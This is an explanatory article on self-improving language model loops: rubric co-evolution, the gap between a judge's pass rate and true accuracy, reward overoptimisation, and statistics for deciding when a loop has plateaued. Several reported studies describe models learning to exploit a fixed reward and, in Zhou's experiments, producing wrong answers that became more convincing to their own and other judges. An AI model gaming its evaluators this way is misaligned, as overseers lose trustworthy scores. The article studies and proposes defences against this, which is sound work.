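Under the equations, the timing of outside data should matter little. In the example with β at 0.2, suppose outside data lowers *U_v* by 0.1. If this happens at the start, the gap grows from 0.2 to 0.3, and the limit falls from 0.667 to 0.5. If it happens after the loop has levelled off at 0.667, it creates a new gap of 0.1, and the solver improves by another 0.167, to 0.5 again. In the researchers' version, outside data lowers *U_v* by a percentage instead of a fixed amount, so the two limits are only approximately equal.

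In most of the experiments, it mattered little whether data was added early or late, and for Phi-4-mini the difference was less than a point. Llama on MATH is a partial exception, because early data beat late data by 2.2 points, more than the reported margins of error. Data added in the eighth epoch has less time to take effect, so adding it early seems safer. But a developer whose loop has already levelled off can still benefit from adding data at that point.

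### Giving the model harder tasks

A loop can also stall because its questions have become too easy. If a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, then by the earlier formula for the generation-verification gap, filtering gains 25 points on questions the model gets right half the time, but only 0.7 points on questions it gets right 99% of the time. Harder questions would widen the gap again, as long as the judge can still tell correct answers from wrong ones. If it accepts 60% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones on the harder set, the gain at 50% accuracy is only 4.5 points.

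Some systems generate the harder questions themselves. Chen and colleagues' survey of recursive self-improvement describes Absolute Zero and R-Zero, in which one copy of a model writes problems and another tries to solve them. In R-Zero, the writer is meant to produce problems at the edge of what the solver can do. The survey reports that this approach works very well where a program can check the answers. Without good checks, the writer tends to settle on a narrow range of problems that are rewarded, and the solver stops getting useful practice.

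### Rubrics that change with the model

On open-ended tasks, a developer can try to keep the judge useful by updating its criteria. In *EvoLM*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to answer questions and to write a rubric for each question. A frozen judge with 1.7 billion parameters applied the rubrics. Training switched between the two tasks every 50 steps. It rewarded answers that scored well under the rubrics, and it rewarded rubrics that separated better answers from worse ones.

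The loop paired a current answer with one from 20 to 100 training steps earlier and labelled the current one as better. This assumes that the model is improving, which is what the loop is supposed to achieve. If training started to make the answers worse, the loop would train the rubrics to reward worse answers.

The table gives average scores on 12 benchmarks after 500 training steps.

| Source of the reward | Average score |
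|---|---|
| Rubrics and answers trained in alternation | 69.3% |
| Rubrics trained first, then frozen | 68.3% |
| Untrained Qwen3-8B writes the rubrics | 67.5% |
| GPT-4.1 writes the rubrics | 66.7% |
| A separate reward model, without rubrics | 59.7% |

Changing the rubrics along with the model gives only a one-point lead over frozen rubrics, and half of that lead comes from a single programming benchmark. Alternating every two steps instead of every 50 gave 67.9%, and replacing the judge with a 4-billion-parameter one gave 66.5%, both below the result for frozen rubrics. With a 0.6-billion-parameter judge, the average was 67.9%, but an earlier version, *Self-Evolving Language Models through Co-evolved Discriminative Rubrics*, reported 70.0% for a judge of that size with a somewhat different reward. Differences of a point or two are therefore hard to interpret.

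The separate reward model's poor result is more striking because the model ranked answers far more accurately than the trained rubrics did, scoring 86.4% on RewardBench 2 compared with their 46.0%. Li and colleagues suspect that the model being trained learned to exploit the fixed reward. High accuracy on a standard set of answers evidently doesn't guarantee a good training signal.

The trained rubrics also became more specific. The share of criteria containing an expected value rose from 6.9% to 19.3%. For one geometry problem, most of the weight went to a criterion requiring the answer 144, so the small judge only had to look for that number. This makes judging much easier, but the model has to solve the problem to write the rubric. If it makes a mistake, the rubric rewards the same mistake in the answers. On such problems, changing the rubrics is a form of sharpening and can't take the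 model beyond what it can work out.

*GenRubric* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) rewards rubrics for agreeing with each other. The model writes eight rubrics for a question, and a fixed language model writes one response to suit each rubric. Every rubric then grades every response. If one rubric for the pan question covers only scrubbing, the response written for it will probably do badly under rubrics that ask about drying and oiling, so the narrow rubric earns a low reward. Additional, smaller rewards encourage criteria that distinguish between responses and don't duplicate each other.

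Judging a rubric by its effects seems sensible, because in one example from *Rubrics on Trial* (2026), comparing the text of two rubrics favoured the one that led to the worse response. But agreement can't reveal a requirement that all eight rubrics leave out. In examples from *RubricArmor* (2026), a missing criterion left a factual error unchecked, and a vague criterion let a wrong answer pass.

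On 700 questions with expert-written rubrics, the 8B version of GenRubric ranked 60.9% of response pairs in the same order as the experts' rubrics, compared with 58.0% for GPT-5.2 and 40.3% for the untrained base model. Many models scored below 50%, most likely because tied scores counted as errors. GenRubric's rubrics were about twice as long as GPT-5.2's, which makes ties less likely. On a correlation measure that allows for ties, GenRubric led GPT-5.2 only slightly, 0.364 to 0.352.

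The comparison with the base model doesn't isolate the effect of the loop either. Before the loop started, the model trained on about 207,000 examples of rubrics, so an unknown part of the improvement came from ordinary supervised training.

### Whether an open-ended loop could escape the limit

The 2026 survey distinguishes bounded self-refinement, which improves a system against a fixed external evaluator, from open-ended self-improvement, in which the system also changes how it evaluates itself. Chen and colleagues conclude that open-ended loops are still limited by their need for grounding (contact with something outside the loop), as well as by computing power and the tendency to collapse.

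Chen and colleagues rank evaluation signals from most to least reliable: proof checkers, running code, learned judges, and a model's own confidence. Across their survey, self-improvement tends to be stronger when the signal is more reliable, though they call this a qualitative pattern and not a measured law. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) found that 69% of 45 self-improving systems relied on a target that a machine can check, such as a test suite or an answer key. Most of the successes are therefore weak evidence about tasks without such a target.

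The survey also cites a more direct test, in which models from three providers criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds without outside feedback. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%, but a single verification step in the third round raised it again. In a theoretical paper, Hector Zenil argues that self-training degrades if the share of outside information shrinks towards zero.

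Tom Schaul is more optimistic. He has argued that a closed system could master any skill if its feedback is informative and matches the goal, its experience is broad enough, and it has enough capacity. AlphaZero comes close to meeting these conditions within a board game. When a model judges its own advice or essays, the difficulty is making sure the feedback matches the goal. Schaul states this as a condition but does not show how to meet it.

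Li and colleagues argue that outside supervision itself limits how far a model can improve. People can't judge work beyond their own ability, and answer keys exist only for some subjects, whereas a model's ability to evaluate should grow as the model improves. This is a fair objection to relying on human labels indefinitely. But their experiment compared methods after 500 steps and didn't establish where any of them would level off, so it can't show that changing the rubrics removes the limit.

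Chen and colleagues leave open whether improving the evaluator inside the loop avoids the problem or just moves it. The evidence in their survey has gaps because one person classified the papers, most of the papers appeared in 2026, and AI companies don't publish everything they do. They also note that nobody has established how little outside information is enough to keep a loop improving. In Rentschler and Roberts's experiment, true answers to 1% of the questions nearly prevented a collapse, which suggests that the amount could be small, at least for grade-school mathematics.

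## Telling real gains from inflated scores

Because a judge's scores can rise from round to round while accuracy stands still, a developer has to check its verdicts against correct labels.

### The judge-truth gap

The judge-truth gap is the share of answers that the judge accepts minus the share that are correct. If a judge accepts 80 of 100 answers and 60 of the 100 are correct, the gap is 20 points.

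As before, *a* is the model's accuracy, and *T* and *F* are the shares of correct and wrong answers that the judge accepts. The judge accepts *aT* + (1 − *a*)*F* of all answers. Subtracting *a* gives:

gap = *aT* + (1 − *a*)*F* − *a* = (1 − *a*)*F* − *a*(1 − *T*)

In words:

gap = (1 − accuracy) × false-accept rate − accuracy × false-reject rate

Suppose a model is right 20% of the time, and its judge accepts 96.5% of the correct answers and 90.6% of the wrong ones. The judge then accepts 91.8% of all answers (19.3% that are correct plus 72.5% that are wrong), a gap of 71.8 percentage points from the model's true accuracy. About four-fifths of the answers it accepts are wrong.

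The gap cannot exceed 1 − *a*, because *F* is at most 1. A model that is right 95% of the time has a gap of at most 5 points, even if its judge accepts everything. A poor judge can also produce a gap of zero. If half the answers are correct and the judge misjudges 30% of the correct ones and 30% of the incorrect ones, the two errors cancel out. A developer should therefore record both error rates as well as the gap.

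### A loop that made wrong answers more convincing

The error rates in the example come from Zhou's *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026). Zhou ran a self-judging loop on Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. In each round, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 GSM8K questions and scored them without seeing the correct answer. Zhou then used DPO to train the model to prefer the answers it had accepted. Zhou also turned off the models' reasoning mode and required a fixed answer format, which kept accuracy low and left many wrong answers for the judge to accept.

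The table shows the results for the 4-billion-parameter model on 1,319 test questions, with the figures after training averaged over three runs.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the judge accepted | 71.6% | 93.8% |
| Answers that were correct | 20.9% | 20.2% |
| Judge-truth gap | about 51 points | about 74 points |

Most of the gap existed before training, and the loop widened it. The loop also used up most of the gain available from filtering answers with the judge. By the earlier formula for the generation-verification gap, keeping only the accepted answers would have raised accuracy by about 7 points before training, but by only about 1 point afterwards.

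A higher pass rate could come from a more lenient judge or from more persuasive answers. To separate the two, Zhou froze the original judge and had it score the wrong answers from before and after training. It accepted 65% of the earlier ones and 89% of the later ones, so the answers had become more persuasive. Length doesn't explain this, because the wrong answers it accepted had become shorter on average.

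A control run used the same algorithm and data but rewarded correct answers instead of ones the judge accepted. Accuracy rose by about 3 points and the gap barely moved, which suggests that the judge's reward was the cause. Over five rounds of the original loop, the pass rate stayed near 90% and accuracy didn't clearly change.

### Why judges from other families make the same mistake

A developer might hope to catch these errors with a different model. Zhou used several other judges, without training them, to score the 4B model's answers.

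| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the model itself) | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama all accept | 43.8% | 55.2% |

None of these judges had the correct answer, so each relied on how plausible an answer looked. Models from different families seem to find similar things plausible. Training against one judge makes wrong answers look better to all of them, and a vote can't reject an answer that looks right to every judge. After training, the three judges unanimously accepted 55% of the wrong answers, compared with the roughly 47% expected if they had made their mistakes independently.

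The evidence is weaker for Llama, whose false-accept rate rose by only 9 points. The model became much worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones, but slightly more than half of that decline came from rejecting more correct answers.

Rewarding only answers that all three judges approved raised the share of wrong answers that all three accepted from 41% to 73%. Qwen3-14B, which was not used in the reward, accepted 85% of the wrong answers, up from 56%.

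### Having the judge answer first

Suppose the correct answer to a word problem is 24, and the model gives 18 with tidy working. An ordinary judge reads the working, finds nothing odd and accepts it. A judge that must first write its own answer will probably write 24 and reject 18. It can accept a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so its false-accept rate cannot be higher than its own error rate on those questions. With reasoning allowed, Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems, which puts the limit at about 7%.

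When told to solve the problem before scoring, the judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. Zhou then required it to write "My answer:" and a solution before any comparison, and counted an answer as accepted only if it matched the judge's own. The false-accept rate fell to 1.2%, although the model's answer was still in view. So a visible answer sways the judge unless the judge has already committed to its own. This fits the earlier test by Zheng and colleagues, in which wrong answers misled GPT-4 on a problem it could solve alone.

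However, the stricter version changes more than the order of steps. It also replaces the judge's free choice of score with a matching rule, and it may let the judge reason at greater length. In a later experiment with Gemma, the ordinary judge could write at most 256 tokens (word pieces), while the judge that solved the problem first had its reasoning mode on and could write 2,048. These differences matter less to a developer who adopts the whole procedure than to someone who wants to know why it works.

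A judge that solved each problem without seeing the model's answer accepted none of about 380 wrong answers when it was used as the training reward. This stopped the scores from inflating, but the model's accuracy on mathematics problems stayed flat.

### How far the result applies

The largest gaps come from models that could not reason normally. When the models could reason normally, they were right 76–88% of the time and the gap was only 0.09 to 0.13, partly because there were few wrong answers for the judge to accept. In one of these tests, the judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers after training.

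Large gaps can also occur without such restrictions. Qwen3-1.7B, reasoning normally, solved about 30% of a set of recent programming problems, and its gap was 27.5 points before any training. Zhou also had the model write 16 programs per problem and kept the one the judge scored highest. This widened the gap from 20 points with a single program to 59, but raised the share of programs that passed the tests only from 27% to 29%.

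Committing first works only if the judge can do the task. On the programming problems, it narrowed the gap from 38 to 23 points for an 8B judge but widened it from 59 to 64 for a 1.7B judge. Committing first also suits tasks whose answers a program can match exactly. Two good explanations of how to clean a cast-iron pan may have almost no sentences in common, so a judge can't reject one for differing from its own. Zhou leaves open-ended tasks to future work and suggests that the judge could commit to a rubric or a test instead.

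The inflation also varies by chance, so a single run may not show it. With Gemma-3-12B as both model and judge, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs and did not rise in the other two.

### Earlier work on optimising against a proxy

Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied a similar problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller "proxy" models on its preferences. As they optimised harder against a proxy, the true reward, as measured by the large model, first rose and then stalled or fell.

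More recently, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived how the possible gain depends on the amount of preference data:

largest true gain ∝ √min(*K*, log *M*)

*M* is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, and *K* measures how far optimisation has moved the model from its starting point. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √log *M* by only about 40%. The best true gains in the experiments closely followed a curve based on √log *M*, although one based on log *M* fitted the smallest proxy's results almost as well.

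A model that judges itself in a loop receives no new outside comparisons, so *M* stays fixed while *K* tends to grow each round. If the formula carries over to such loops, extra rounds will eventually move the model further than its original labels justify. Using DPO instead of a separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), which cites similar declines with DPO.

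New labels in every round reduce the problem but don't remove it. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds with fresh labels from a simulated human. The proxy's scores came closer to the true ones, but most methods gained little after the third round and some overoptimisation remained. Restarting each round from the original model, as *Self-Taught Evaluators* does, was safest because a model that had already overoptimised was hard to repair.

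### When accuracy rises and other abilities fall

Even a real gain in accuracy can overstate how much a model has improved. In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2025) trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters for five rounds on the models' own answers to mathematics, programming and common-sense questions. They used the correct labels to choose which answers to train on, so a poor judge can't explain the results. They compared fine-tuning on correct answers, DPO on pairs of correct and wrong answers, and alternating between the two.

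Accuracy on the first attempt generally rose, then levelled off or dipped after four or five rounds. With the alternating method, for example, Mistral-7B went from about 62% to 73% on GSM8K. A closer examination of Mistral included testing it on algebra problems from the harder MATH benchmark after training it on GSM8K.

| Measure | Fine-tuning | DPO | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-attempt accuracy on the trained task | Rose | Rose | Rose |
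| Variety of answers | Fell | Fell | Fell |
| Accuracy on unfamiliar algebra | Fell | Rose | Fell |
| Relative difference between easy and hard algebra | Widened | Widened | Widened |

Wu and colleagues call this pattern self-improvement reversal. They argue that DPO's gain on algebra came from easier problems at the expense of harder ones, but their measure alone can't establish this. The measure is the accuracy gap between the easiest and hardest levels, divided by accuracy on the easiest level. If accuracy rose from 60% to 72% on easy problems and from 12% to 13% on hard ones, the measure would worsen from 0.80 to 0.82 even though the model had improved on both.

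The researchers also gave the first model up to 64 tries at each problem that it had missed and a later model had solved. It solved nearly all of them. Later rounds therefore seem to have made existing abilities more reliable and added few new ones. The mathematics and programming results are better evidence for this than the common-sense test, which has five options per question, so 64 random guesses would almost certainly include the right one.

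Larger models may generalise better. When Wu and colleagues repeated the alternating method with Llama-2-70B, accuracy rose on MATH as well as GSM8K, though the variety of answers still fell.

### How many test items a claimed plateau needs

Researchers often say that a loop has levelled off when the last round brought no significant gain. On a small test, that may only mean that the test couldn't detect one. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for planning the size of a test. For an 80% chance of detecting a real gain, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, it becomes:

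items needed = 7.85 × variance / gain²

Suppose a judge's verdicts are right about 74% of the time, and a developer wants to detect a gain of 2 percentage points. If the developer tests the old and new checkpoints (saved versions of the model) on different items, the variance of the difference in score on a single item is 2 × 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.385. Each checkpoint then needs 7.85 × 0.385 / 0.02², or about 7,500 items.

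Testing both checkpoints on the same items takes far fewer items than testing them on separate sets, because an item that is easy or hard for both doesn't affect the difference in their scores. If one checkpoint is right and the other wrong on 10% of the items, the variance of the per-item difference is about 0.10, and detecting a 2-point gain takes only about 2,000 items. Detecting a 1-point gain would take four times as many, whether the checkpoints are tested on the same items or separate ones.

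For paired results of this kind, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends McNemar's test, which uses only the items where the checkpoints differ. When two checkpoints disagree on 10% of 2,000 items, a 2-point gain means the new checkpoint corrects 120 old mistakes and makes 80 new ones. If the checkpoints were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time.

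Small tests also exaggerate the gains they do detect. With 250 items, about as many as in RecurSE's hard-rules test, and the same 10% disagreement, a gain has to reach about 4 points to count as significant. If the true gain is 1 point, any significant measured gain will be nearly four times the true gain or more.

To claim a plateau, a developer should show that any remaining gain is too small to matter. Suppose accuracy rises by 0.3 points on 2,000 paired items, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1.1 to +1.7 points. The data rule out a gain of 2 points but not one of 1.5, so the developer has to decide beforehand how large a gain would justify another round. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) fixes such limits in advance and also compares two samples from the same model, where any difference must come from chance or the measurement.

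These calculations assume the items are independent. Twenty verdicts on each of 100 questions give less information than 2,000 independent items, because verdicts on the same question tend to be right or wrong together. Miller found that accounting for this kind of grouping tripled the standard error on one reading test. The paper on disposition drift cites a finding that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40–60% too small. If so, a nominal 95% interval would contain the true value about 57–76% of the time.

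When labelled questions are scarce, answering each one several times can help detect smaller differences. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten cuts the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. But more answers can't make up for a narrow choice of questions.

### Picking the best of many checkpoints

Suppose a loop saves 20 equally accurate checkpoints, and a developer tests each on the same 250 items. Some will score higher by luck. If any two checkpoints differ on 10% of the items, the luck that separates their scores has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points per checkpoint, and the best of the 20 will on average score about 2.6 points above its true accuracy. A developer who reports that score as an improvement will be reporting a gain that doesn't exist. With 2,000 items, the expected overstatement falls to about 0.9 points.

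Comparing more checkpoints makes this worse, because each one is another chance for a lucky score. Real checkpoints differ in quality, so a smaller share of the winner's lead is due to luck, but some of it still is. The same thing can happen when choosing among prompts, and it probably did with Wahi's final judging prompt.

The solution is to choose the checkpoint using one set of items and measure its accuracy on another, which should stay unused until the choice is final. If the developer sees the result and then picks a different checkpoint, the second set has become part of the selection too.

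### A procedure for measuring and stopping

A developer can guard against most of these problems by deciding how to measure the loop before running it.

1. Fix the held-out truth first. Collect labelled questions that never appear in training, in a prompt or in the reward, and divide them into one set for monitoring and another for the final result. Measuring the false-accept rate to within 5 points can take about 385 wrong answers. A model that is right 20% of the time produces that many in fewer than 500 attempts, but one that is right 90% of the time needs almost 3,900. On open-ended tasks, people have to supply the labels, and a second person should check a sample of them.

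2. Record the judge's pass rate and the true accuracy in every round, along with both error rates. A frozen copy of the original judge should also score the new answers, to show whether they have become more persuasive. Having the current judge score a fixed set of old answers shows whether it has become more lenient, as the judge in *Meta-Rewarding* did.

3. Test on unfamiliar tasks. Include problems of a different kind and report accuracy at each level of difficulty, since an average can hide losses on the hardest ones. Tracking pass@*k* at a large *k* will reveal any loss of rare correct answers.

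4. Compare the loop with spending the same compute on sampling. The starting model can answer each question several times and choose by majority vote or with its own judge, without access to the correct answer. Sampling costs more on every future question, while the loop has a large initial cost. One round of *Meta-Rewarding* takes up to 970,000 model calls, for example. If the alternative is to write 16 answers per question instead of one, the same number of calls would cover the extra answers for about 65,000 questions. This ignores the cost of training and differences in the length of calls, but it gives a rough idea of when the loop is worth running.

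5. Set the stopping rule in advance. It should specify the smallest gain worth having, the largest acceptable rise in false acceptance, and which checkpoint to keep. RecurSE's stopping index is one such rule, though any rule needs a final test on fresh items. Testing many rounds also increases the risk of a false alarm. Ten independent tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance of producing at least one, so the developer should use a stricter level for each. *evalci* (2026) applied a correction of this kind to a public comparison of models, and a third of the differences between neighbouring ranks were not significant.

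The table shows an invented loop, monitored on 2,000 items, in which successive rounds disagree on 10% of the items. For simplicity, it uses ordinary 95% intervals. The developer has decided to stop once the interval rules out a gain of 2 points, and to keep the last version whose gain over the previous round was clearly above zero.

| Round | Judge accepts | True accuracy | Wrong answers accepted | 95% interval for the gain in accuracy |
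|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 78% | 70.0% | 34% | |
| 1 | 82% | 73.0% | 41% | +1.6 to +4.4 points |
| 2 | 86% | 74.1% | 55% | −0.3 to +2.5 points |
| 3 | 91% | 74.3% | 74% | −1.2 to +1.6 points |

The rule stops the loop after round three and keeps the round-one model. Version two may be slightly more accurate, but the test can't confirm this, and version two's judge accepts many more wrong answers. A developer who saw only the judge's pass rate would have thought round three brought the largest improvement and would probably have started a fourth.
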